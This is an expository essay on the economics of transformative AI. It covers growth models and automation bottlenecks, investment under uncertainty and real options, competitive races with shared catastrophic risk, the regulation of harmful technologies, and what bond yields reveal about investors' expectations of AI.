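If half of all tasks become free, twice as many people do the remaining tasks, so the economy completes twice as many of them. If machines also double the output of the free tasks, total output doubles. If machines produce ten times as much as before, total output rises to 3.3 times its original level, and if they produce a hundred times as much, it rises to 3.9 times. The gains shrink because abundant, cheap software and legal advice can only partly make up for a shortage of nursing and construction. Under these assumptions, making AI better at what it already does soon adds very little, while extending it to new tasks adds a lot. Total output can rise to at most 25 times its original level if 80% of tasks become free and 100 times if 90% do, and there is no limit if all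 of them do.

The elasticity matters just as much. When half of tasks become free, the limit is 2 times with an elasticity of zero but 32 times with an elasticity of 0.8. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, and report that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. There is no limit when the elasticity is above 1. The calculation also assumes that people get no better at the remaining tasks, which would be wrong if AI sped up research or training.

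Output can grow rapidly for a while even if its level is limited. If half of all tasks became free over ten years and output reached its limit, it would grow by about 15% a year. If this took thirty years, growth would be 4.7% a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its GATE model may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks limits output to about twice its original level. Output growing by 20% a year would reach that limit in four years unless automation continued.

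The history of computing suggests that bottlenecks limit growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Chad Jones, who also worked on the Anthropic Institute model, as saying that a desk today holds "roughly 100 million times the computing power" of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. Jones attributes this to weak links, the tasks computers could not do, which continued to limit output. He and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea to AI in a paper where output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026).

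This history is weaker evidence about AI that can do most kinds of work. Computers became vastly better at a limited set of tasks, and the calculation predicts small gains in that case. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine arguments against explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. They think AI that could broadly replace human labour might speed up growth about tenfold, partly because an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human population.

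Models that assume human-level AI can also produce moderate growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI systems do any job at least as well as a person and can copy themselves. Average growth in Agent World is 4% to 6% a year between 2025 and 2045, far below Korinek and Suh's 18%. Growth is on average 3.8 percentage points faster than in Tool World, but the median difference is 2.6 points because a few simulations grow explosively. The results depend most on how much computing power it takes to run an AI agent and how much the economy invests in computing.

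### Large capability gains with 4% to 5% growth

Moll and Imas, who suggest a baseline of 4% to 5% growth for the next 10 to 15 years, accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. In a slightly modified textbook model, as in Korinek and Suh's, growth explodes because diminishing returns weaken or disappear when capital replaces labour. But Moll and Imas think the real economy is unlikely to meet the conditions for this.

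They first ask readers to consider how rich a country will be before choosing a growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, since people easily underestimate compounding. It is a weaker argument against someone who expects AGI, because our sense of which incomes are plausible comes from a world where only people could do most of the work.

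Moll and Imas then list five assumptions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what firms automate, rather than shifting towards human care, land or other goods that still need people or scarce inputs. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-enabled cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Finally, AI has to automate research, so that technology improves explosively.

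The list is a good guide to what could go wrong, but the models do not support the claim that all five are necessary. Korinek and Suh get 18% growth with no improvement in technology other than automation. In the extreme scenario for 2030, growth reaches 15.4% although the stock of ideas grows by only 2.0% a year, compared with 1.7% without AI. Automated research seems more important for keeping growth in double digits. A burst of growth from automating cognitive work has to fade as that work runs out, unless robots or new technology sustain it.

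Some of the assumptions also concern capability. To automate the whole economy, AI would have to run firms' operations from end to end and do physical work, as well as answer hard questions. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Imas and other co-authors have since argued that the timing may depend on two thresholds, competence at individual tasks and coordination within firms. If AI can already do the tasks but cannot yet coordinate them, part of what looks like slow adoption is a lack of capability.

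The philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel have bet against Moll that, by the end of 2033, US GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within one year. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Moll would pay $80,000 if it does and receive $20,000 if it does not. The economist Robin Hanson is on Moll's side.

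At those stakes, the bet favours MacAskill and Patel if the chance of such a year is above 20%, and Moll if it is below. The bet is a rough guide to their beliefs, since people also bet to draw attention to an argument, and $80,000 may matter less to someone whose country has just become 15% richer. The bet is also narrower than the essay. Growth of 12% in 2032 would contradict the essay's claim about double digits, but Moll would still win the bet. Growth in the extreme scenario would just exceed the 15% threshold.

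Moll and Imas call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast. Their baseline, like the scenarios, has no probability distribution, so readers cannot tell how much weight they give to growth of 7% or 9%.

### Making decisions without probabilities

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and write that none can be ruled out today. A decision-maker can still use the scenarios to estimate what is at stake in each, which is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose it costs 0.2% of GDP to build a system that can quickly pay income support to millions of displaced office workers. If the system would be useless in the modest and substantial scenarios but would prevent losses worth 4% of GDP in the extreme one, it is worth building if the chance of the extreme scenario is above 5%. A minister who is unsure whether that chance is 10% or 30%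 can therefore still approve the plan.

The method fails when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If the system cost 0.8% of GDP, the break-even chance would be 20%, and the same minister could not use the method to decide.

Budgeting is harder still, because it requires a figure for expected revenue, which depends on the weight given to each scenario. With weights of 80%, 18% and 2% on the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, GDP in 2030 is on average 3.4% higher than without AI. With weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, it is 11.6% higher, and the extreme scenario accounts for 8.1 percentage points of that. The model provides no basis for choosing between these two sets of weights.

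Percentages from simulations can be mistaken for the probability that AI capabilities will materialise. Sytsma draws many combinations of inputs at random and finds that Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of them. Every simulation of Agent World assumes that developers have made autonomous AI work safely, so the 2% reflects uncertainty about the economy once that has happened, not the chance that autonomous AI will disappoint.

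The three scenarios for 2030 also leave out some outcomes that would worry a finance ministry. AI spreads further in all of them, and the model has no recessions or financial crises, so it cannot show what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI and cut their spending.

Decision-makers can use scenarios to choose what to watch. Statisticians can at least try to measure the inputs, such as how much work people do with AI and how long displaced workers take to find jobs. Korinek and colleagues think it may become clearer within a year or two which path the economy is on. But almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027, and a retraining or income-support programme that takes three years to set up would have to start before then to be ready by 2030.

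## Models of investment when success is uncertain

A scenario fixes AI's path in advance, so doubt about that path cannot affect what anyone in the model does. In practice, companies decide how many chips to buy and how large a system to train before they know what they will get, and those decisions help determine how capable AI becomes. To represent this, economists have to model investors' decisions as well as the technology.

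### How GATE turns spending into automation

In the GATE model, an imaginary planner divides each year's world output between consumption, AI chips, research into better chips and software, and other capital. The planner aims to maximise a typical household's welfare over all future years.

Spending on chips and research increases what Epoch AI calls effective compute, computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. The planner can use effective compute to train a larger system, which extends the range of tasks AI can do, or to run more copies of existing systems, which adds "digital workers" to the tasks AI can already do. Either use raises output, and the planner can invest part of the increase in more AI.

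In the model, the share of tasks AI can do stays at its starting level until compute passes a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do all tasks. If the starting share were 10% and full automation lay six tenfold increases above the threshold, each increase would add 15 points.

With the default settings, the planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI considers that growth rate extremely unlikely and built three optional additions that might lower it. One makes investors unsure how far automation can go.

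### How the planner learns

To use this option, the user specifies a set of possible links from compute to automation. All of them follow the same line at first, but one continues to full automation while each of the others levels off at a ceiling the user chooses. The user then gives each link a prior probability, its probability before any new evidence arrives.

The planner chooses the plan with the highest expected welfare:

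expected welfare = p₁ × W(plan, link 1) + p₂ × W(plan, link 2) + …

where p₁ is the probability of link 1, and W is the household's welfare over all future years if that link is the true one. The planner also takes into account that later evidence will allow a change of plan.

As training runs grow, the planner sees how much AI can automate at each level of compute. The planner rules out any link between compute and automation that predicted something else, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% probability that automation stops at 30% of tasks, a 30% probability that it stops at 60%, and a 20% probability that it reaches 100%. Until AI can do 30% of tasks, the three links make identical predictions, so the planner learns nothing. Once automation passes 30%, the planner rules out the 30% ceiling, and the probability of full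 automation rises from 20% to 40%. Once automation passes 60%, that probability rises to 100%.

Real evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence in GATE. A developer whose new system disappoints may have reached a ceiling or made a training mistake that a rival will avoid. GATE's planner never has to distinguish between the two, because a single observation permanently rules out a link.

The planner also learns only by training larger systems. If training runs stop growing, the probabilities stay where they are, however many years pass.

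### What doubt does to investment and growth

Epoch AI tested a scenario with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can reach 100%. It also added a research-spillover wedge to reflect that a company earns only part of the value of its discoveries because others can copy them. It set the wedge at 10, so the planner values a dollar of research at ten cents. Together, the two changes cut initial AI investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. The wedge alone barely changes investment, so most of the fall comes from adding uncertainty about how far automation can go.

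Part of the fall reflects lower expected automation rather than uncertainty. The default planner is certain of full automation, while the doubtful one expects an average ceiling of 65%. Isolating the effect of uncertainty would require comparing the doubtful planner with one who knows that automation will stop at 65%.

The 15% figure is also high because even GATE's bad outcome includes large gains from automation. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in GATE is about 0.6, so if 30% of tasks became free and workers moved to the rest, the economy's effective labour could rise to about 2.5 times what it would be with no automation. A planner who was sure of the 30% ceiling would probably still invest heavily. Many sceptics have a much worse outcome in mind, such as systems that never become reliable enough to do more than a few per cent of tasks unsupervised.

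The third addition prevents people whose tasks AI takes over from moving to tasks that still require human workers. With all three additions, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that most of the obvious objections do not rule out large accelerations in growth. But the result is a weak test of investor doubt, because by the time automation reaches 40%, the planner knows that the 30% ceiling was wrong. Doubt affects growth at that point only through the chips and research that the planner did not fund earlier.

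In every run of GATE, the true link is the one that reaches full automation. Epoch AI made this choice because it is mainly interested in the transition to AGI. The planner may believe that automation has a 50% chance of stopping at 30%, but automation never stops there. GATE can therefore represent investors' doubts about success but not failure itself, and its growth path is still a forecast conditional on AI succeeding. An unconditional forecast would also need the path on which automation stops at 30% and leaves the planner with chips bought for a larger market.

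### Epoch AI's reservations

Epoch AI says it designed GATE for qualitative insights, not precise predictions. It admits it cannot fully explain why optimal investment in the model is so much higher than actual investment. Its possible explanations include fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism among investors. It also accepts that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. On balance, it still treats the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

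The gap seems at least as likely to reflect a problem with the model. A planner counts every benefit to households, whereas a company counts only its own revenue. If competition forces AI developers to sell at low prices, most of the benefit goes to their customers, and the wedge does not account for this because it applies only to research. Epoch AI itself lists the lack of competition between firms as a significant limitation. GATE also has no markets, so it has no wages or interest rates to compare with real ones.

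Other omissions could make the results too high or too low. GATE has no limit on training data and treats physical and office work alike, which probably makes automation too fast. It also leaves out any speed-up in research outside AI, which probably makes growth too slow. Epoch AI also worries that adding obstacles until the results look sensible would only build in the answer it expected. It concludes that people should be less confident in both directions. For example, it finds it hard to justify a probability below 1% or above 99% that growth above 30% a year is possible by the end of the century.

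### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* sets out the standard theory of spending that an investor cannot get back but can postpone. It uses much simpler projects than GATE does, which makes it easier to see why doubt changes the timing of investment.

Suppose a project costs 100 and turns out to be worth either 220 or 20, with even odds. Investing now is worth

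0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 20 − 100 = 20

A manager who has to decide now or never should go ahead. But suppose everyone will know in a year which outcome is the true one. A manager who waits can then invest only if the project is worth 220. At a discount rate of 10% a year, waiting is worth

0.5 × (220 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = 54.5

Waiting is better by 34.5, even though investing today would be profitable on average. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that investing uses up the option to wait, so the value of that option is part of the cost of investing now.

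The gain from waiting depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If the project would be worth either 170 or 70, investing now would be worth 20 and waiting would be worth 31.8. If it would certainly be worth 120, investing now would still be worth 20 but waiting would be worth only 18.2, so the manager should invest at once.

Whether to wait also depends on how much of the money is lost if the project fails. In the example, investing now would be as good for the manager as waiting only if a failed project could be sold a year later for about 98 of the 100 it cost. That is unlikely for specialised equipment. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which loses its value to every steel company at once when demand for steel falls. A data centre built for AI has the same problem, since its owner would most want to sell it when AI had also disappointed the potential buyers.

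The option to wait greatly raises the chance of success an investor needs to justify investing immediately. If the manager must invest now or never, the project is worth doing when the chance of success is above 40%. If the manager can wait a year to find out whether it would succeed, investing immediately is worthwhile only when that chance is above 88%. Two companies could therefore agree that AI has a 70% chance of delivering what a project needs, and the one that can wait would be right to hold back while the other went ahead.

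### When only investment reveals the answer

The example assumes that the answer arrives by itself, which is often untrue. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, uses the term "technical uncertainty" for uncertainty about a project's difficulty that can be resolved only by carrying out the project. His model covers projects with a known payoff and an unknown cost, but the same reasoning applies when the payoff is unknown.

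Suppose the first 10 of the 100 pays for a pilot, and only the pilot can show, a year later, whether the project is worth 220 or 20. If the result is good, the manager spends the other 90. Starting the pilot is worth

0.5 × (220 − 90) ÷ 1.1 − 10 = 49.1

The manager now learns nothing by waiting, so the choice would be the same a year later. Postponing the pilot until then would reduce its value today to 44.6. The manager should start the pilot immediately but not yet commit the other 90.

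The table compares the value of each choice at different chances of success. The figures for waiting apply when it will become clear without any action whether the investment would succeed, and the figures for the pilot apply when only the pilot can reveal this.

| Chance of success | Invest everything now | Wait a year for the answer | Start the pilot now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −60 | 10.9 | 1.8 |
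| 25% | −30 | 27.3 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
| 75% | 70 | 81.8 | 78.6 |
| 90% | 100 | 98.2 | 96.4 |

The pilot is worth starting even if the chance of success is only 9%, because the manager risks 10 to test a project that might earn far more. Someone who thinks AI will very likely disappoint can therefore have good reason to pay for experiments with it, so a company's spending on early trials is poor evidence that it expects success.

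A pilot is less valuable if its result can be wrong. If the pilot in the 50% row gave the right answer only 80% of the time, starting it would be worth 30.9. If it were right less than about 68% of the time, the manager would do better to skip it and invest everything immediately. This is a serious concern with AI because a system can perform well in a short trial and still fail too often for daily use.

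### Who can afford to wait

A hospital or bank considering an AI purchase can learn a lot by waiting, since developers will show what their next systems can do whether or not it buys one. A developer who wants to know whether a training run ten times larger will produce a better system has to pay for the run or hope that a rival does. Nobody will find out unless at least one developer goes ahead.

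GATE's planner acts for the whole world and so faces technical uncertainty. Doubt reduces the planner's investment, which may seem to contradict the theory that technical uncertainty encourages investment. This is partly because doubt makes the technology less promising, and probably also because technical uncertainty encourages only spending that produces information. Most of the value of chips that run AI across the economy depends on whether the capabilities materialise, so a doubtful planner has reason to hold back on those chips while continuing to train larger systems.

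The cost of investing can also change while a company waits. In an example from Pindyck, a project with a payoff of 3.2 costs 3 today and will cost either 2 or 4 next year, with equal probability. With an interest rate of zero, investing now is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.6, because an investor who waits can drop the project if the cost rises. This kind of uncertainty encourages delay, since costs change whether or not the investor does anything. An AI developer faces both kinds of uncertainty, because it can discover what a larger system will do only by training one, and meanwhile chips may become cheaper or more expensive. It also has to plan before it knows how much AI its customers will buy, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) treats as the key variable in AI firms' decisions.

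For companies that use AI, the prospect of better systems can be a reason to delay. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by Gaurav Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, explains this through the share of future improvement that an installed system can capture. A company that builds its work closely around one model may have to pay for much of the installation again to benefit from the next. If running the system teaches the company nothing extra, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* gives a simple condition: faster expected progress favours waiting over deploying whenever

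chance that deploying later will pay > share of improvement the installed system captures

Suppose that a company is 80% sure it will want AI next year, and that a system installed today would capture half of any improvement. News that AI is progressing faster then strengthens the case for waiting. If the company could easily replace the model inside its system and thereby capture 90% of the improvement, the same news would strengthen the case for deploying now.

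The paper is theoretical, so it cannot show how many companies are in either position. But it weakens the common inference that companies adopt AI slowly because their managers doubt it will become much more capable. Managers may also wait because they are confident it will, and do not want to install a system that will soon be out of date.

The same paper treats a pilot as both a test of the technology and a way for a company to build skills, such as preparing its data and checking AI's output. On this view, a pilot can be worthwhile even if everyone already knows how good AI will be, and it is better than waiting whenever the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost.

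### When a rival might get there first

The calculations so far assume that the opportunity will still be there in a year. Waiting is worth less if a competitor might take it first. In the original example, waiting is worth 54.5 without a competitor. If a competitor might move first during the year and leave nothing, waiting is still better than investing now as long as the chance of that is below 63%.

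Competition can remove the value of waiting altogether. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) describes two identical firms, where whichever invests first gets everything. Each wants to invest just before the other. If one plans to invest when its chance of success reaches 88%, the other will invest at 87%, and the first will respond by moving earlier still. They stop only when investing is barely profitable, which in the example here is at 40%, the same threshold as under the simple now-or-never rule.

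In her full model, each firm pays to start a research project and the breakthrough comes at a random time. A firm that starts later can still win, so waiting keeps some of its value. One firm may start early and the other follow, or both may wait even longer than a single firm would, because each knows that starting will prompt the other to start. She compares the waiting firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints.

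Which result better fits the AI industry depends largely on how much the leader gains. If competitors can match a new system within months, being first is worth less, and companies have less reason to rush. If the first company to build AGI could keep its lead for good, the pressure to invest early would be much stronger. In that case, large investments would be weak evidence that companies are confident of success. A company might invest with a 45% chance of success because it fears a rival, even though it would require a chance of nearly 90% if it had no rivals.

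Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this kind of model to a race for AGI in which a badly designed system could harm everyone. A simplified version has two competitors. The first to deploy pays 10 and faces a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 1,000. If there is no disaster, the first gains 100 and the other gets nothing. Deploying first is worth

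0.8 × 100 − 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −130

while coming second is worth −200, because the second competitor suffers the same disaster. Each would rather be first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. The expected loss of 200 is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. Raising the cost of the disaster from 1,000 to 10,000 would not make either competitor more willing to wait.

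This depends on the strong assumption that someone will deploy anyway and that the risk is the same whoever does. If waiting allowed one competitor to build a safer system, or made the other less likely to rush, the loss from a disaster would matter again. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, both sides choose whether to hold back before the race begins. Mutual restraint is then stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

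### Learning about harm

In the models discussed so far, investors mostly wait to find out whether AI will work. A government may have reason to wait even if it is sure that AI will work, because it does not know how much harm AI will do.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The potential damage from misuse grows with the technology's capabilities.

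A planner starts with some probability that a disaster will come and lowers it for every year without one. In a numerical example, the probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If nothing has happened, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors switch to the new technology first and the most dangerous last.

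One model assumes that half of the sectors using a new technology could not switch back to the old one, and that damage from the new technology ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with it. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, it is best to take about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it is best to take almost 60 years.

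Solving their equation for the dates in between shows that the faster technology is ahead until about year 22 and then falls behind. Its first sectors should switch after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one.

Faster improvement lengthens the later wait for two reasons. It makes a future disaster more damaging, and it shifts more of the technology's benefits into the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference. Both reasons depend on the damage being large. If a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the new technology produces there, faster improvement makes it best to switch sooner.

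The example illustrates the mechanism but is a weak basis for a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman obtained the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for less extreme harms, and they warn of huge uncertainty about which values to use. The growth advantage of 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points a year is also far above Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points from AI over the next decade. The model is about what to do with a technology that succeeds, whereas his other paper estimates how much AI will add to productivity.

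The case for delay in this model depends heavily on the assumption that evidence of harm comes with time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, where harm shows up only when people use AI, so wider use reveals it sooner.

Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but would cause damage of 4 if it is harmful, and next period's results count for 90% of this period's. If the chance of harm is 30%, using AI for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, everyone stops. If it is not, they gain another 1. The total is

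−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43

so it is best to adopt AI everywhere at once, even though the first period brings an expected loss. This is the reasoning behind the pilot, applied to harm.

The case for adopting AI everywhere immediately requires that people can stop using it. If adoption were irreversible, full use would reveal harm that nobody could then undo. With the same benefits and damage but a 20% chance of harm, the best course is to adopt AI everywhere immediately if adoption is reversible, but in only about 69% of uses at first if it is not.

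Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. A laboratory can test whether a system will help someone write malicious software without releasing it to the public, but it cannot test whether years of using AI in schools will weaken pupils' ability to think for themselves. People may have to use AI in schools to discover that harm, and may then be unable to stop, since education is one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples of adoption that may be hard to reverse. A trial in a few schools would be a sensible compromise, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest experiments of this kind as a subject for later work.

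Learning about capability and learning about harm can also lead to opposite decisions. In GATE, each sign that automation can go further makes the planner more willing to invest. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more capable technology is also more dangerous, so the same sign could justify keeping it out of the riskiest sectors for longer. GATE leaves out such harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman treat the new technology's rate of improvement as known, so a government that is unsure about both capability and harm cannot rely on either model alone.

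## What interest rates reveal about expected AI success

When investors lend to a government for 30 years, the interest they demand depends partly on how rich they expect to be when the loan ends. If they were confident that AI would soon transform growth, bond yields should already reflect that confidence. Economists have therefore tried to infer investors' expectations from yields.

The useful measure is the real interest rate, the return after inflation. US Treasury bonds known as TIPS make payments that rise with consumer prices, so their yields show real rates fairly directly.

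### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who do not expect to survive also have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so interest rates rise. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

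The standard formula appears in their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). With the risk of death as a separate term, it is:

real interest rate = impatience + risk of death + γ × expected growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

Here γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, and the variance measures how uncertain growth is. Korinek and Suh set γ at 2. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes.

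Setting γ to 1 gives logarithmic utility, where each 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount to welfare. With impatience at 1% and no fear of extinction, the real interest rate is 3% if everyone is certain of 2% growth and 31% if everyone is certain of 30% growth.

Expected growth does not always raise interest rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if new products stop extra spending from becoming less valuable as people get richer. In both cases, a risk of extinction would still raise rates.

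### Two readings of low rates

At the end of 2022, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues compared this with a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity dies out.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
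|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The 45% row is based on a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect AI to arrive that soon and were "decisively rejecting" forecasts that put it less than ten years away.

They offered two readings of the low rates. If investors were right, people with short AI timelines should lengthen them. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on higher rates. They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone.

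They found the first reading reasonable, since professional investors rarely leave that much money unclaimed. But the bet is less attractive than its potential profit would imply, because it pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Even then, the winnings would be worth little if AI had already made the investor rich, and nothing if it had killed them.

The argument also needs evidence that growth expectations affect interest rates. In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues used professional forecasts covering 89 countries. Where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher over ten years, real yields on inflation-linked bonds were 0.60 to 0.65 points higher. The paper also estimated real rates for many more countries by subtracting expected inflation from yields on ordinary bonds. By that measure, the difference was only 0.19 points, and growth expectations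 explained about 1% of the variation in rates.

The direction of the relationship is therefore better established than its size. The correlations also come from ordinary economies, where nobody was forecasting growth of 20% or 30%. A June 2026 version of the paper again finds that real rates rise with expected and actual growth, as Andrews and Farboodi report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026).

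### What uncertainty does to a bond's yield

The jump from 3% to 31% applies when everyone is certain of the outcome. A small chance of very fast growth has much less effect, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose people have logarithmic utility and a bond pays a fixed real amount in 30 years. If growth is certain to be 20% a year instead of 2%, the bond's yield is 18 percentage points higher. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that AI succeeds and growth is 20%, and that otherwise growth stays at 2%.

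With 2% growth, people are 1.8 times as rich after 30 years, so a dollar paid then is worth about 55 cents to them in today's terms. With 20% growth they are about 400 times as rich, and the same dollar is worth a quarter of a cent. Leaving out impatience, which is the same in every case, the bond's price is

0.9 × 0.549 + 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.494

Almost all of that price comes from the case in which AI fails. The bond's price is about a tenth lower than it would be if AI had no chance of success. Spread over 30 years, that difference adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the annual yield.

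| Chance of 20% growth | Rise in average growth (points) | Rise in the bond's yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 16.2 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Raising the chance of success from 90% to 100% increases the yield more than raising it from zero to 90%. Even if success brought infinite growth, a 10% chance of success would add only 0.35 percentage points, because the bond can lose at most its whole value in a tenth of cases. A 10% chance of extinction has the same effect for the same reason.

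Chow and colleagues explain in their first version that investors give more weight to outcomes in which they are poorer, and the figures in their table already allow for uncertainty. In those figures, the real rate rises by roughly the yearly chance that AI arrives. A 13% yearly chance, which gives even odds of arrival within five years, adds 13 percentage points to the rate in their model. Whether the AI is safe matters much less. In their main case, raising the chance that AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

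Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors did not confidently expect transformative AI within a few years, but weak evidence about whether they saw a modest chance of it. Assuming no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts a 30-year real rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate at the end of 2022. An error that large could hide the entire effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

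*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) draws a much stronger conclusion, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. A one-year rate mostly reflects the coming year, so it is a poor guide to events in the 2030s. The paper also cites a 30-year rate of 1.6%, which is more relevant but could not distinguish a 1% chance of AGI from a 10% chance.

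### Real yields since 2022

Real rates are no longer low. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, puts the 30-year real yield at about 2.95% on 24 September 2026 and calls a yield near 3% a rarity not seen in 25 years. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in 10-year nominal yields between late February and late September came from higher real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

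The 30-year yield has risen by about 1.35 points since the end of 2022. If AI were the only cause, the example above would imply that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of 20% growth from zero to about one in three. But other factors may have contributed, and companies' heavy borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up even if investors don't expect AI to transform growth. Horwich (2026) reports in the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that lower investment in housing is offsetting this upward pressure for now.

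Estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that news about government deficits accounted for roughly a fifth of the rise, and news about AI and monetary policy for none of it. They call the rise a puzzle. Their data end in September 2025, so they do not cover the increase in 2026.

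In March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that rates had risen but were still far below what they would be if investors expected 30% growth soon. He attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and thinks an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. This claim is narrower than the one in the 2023 essay, and the bond example supports it.

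### How yields respond to new AI models

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how rates changed around AI news. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors learn something about AI's future from these releases, yields should move more around those dates than around others.

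Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders already had access to the model, and lasted for at least six weeks afterward.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time over 30 days on either side. A second test, which shifted the yield data in time, gave 8% and 15% for the same two windows. This is moderate evidence that yields fall around releases in general.

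The pattern is clearer when they separate good news from bad. They used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to see whether the predicted date of general AI moved closer or further away around each release. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved closer. For these, the chance of a result this extreme was 0.7% over the shorter window and 4% over the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 releases where the date moved further away.

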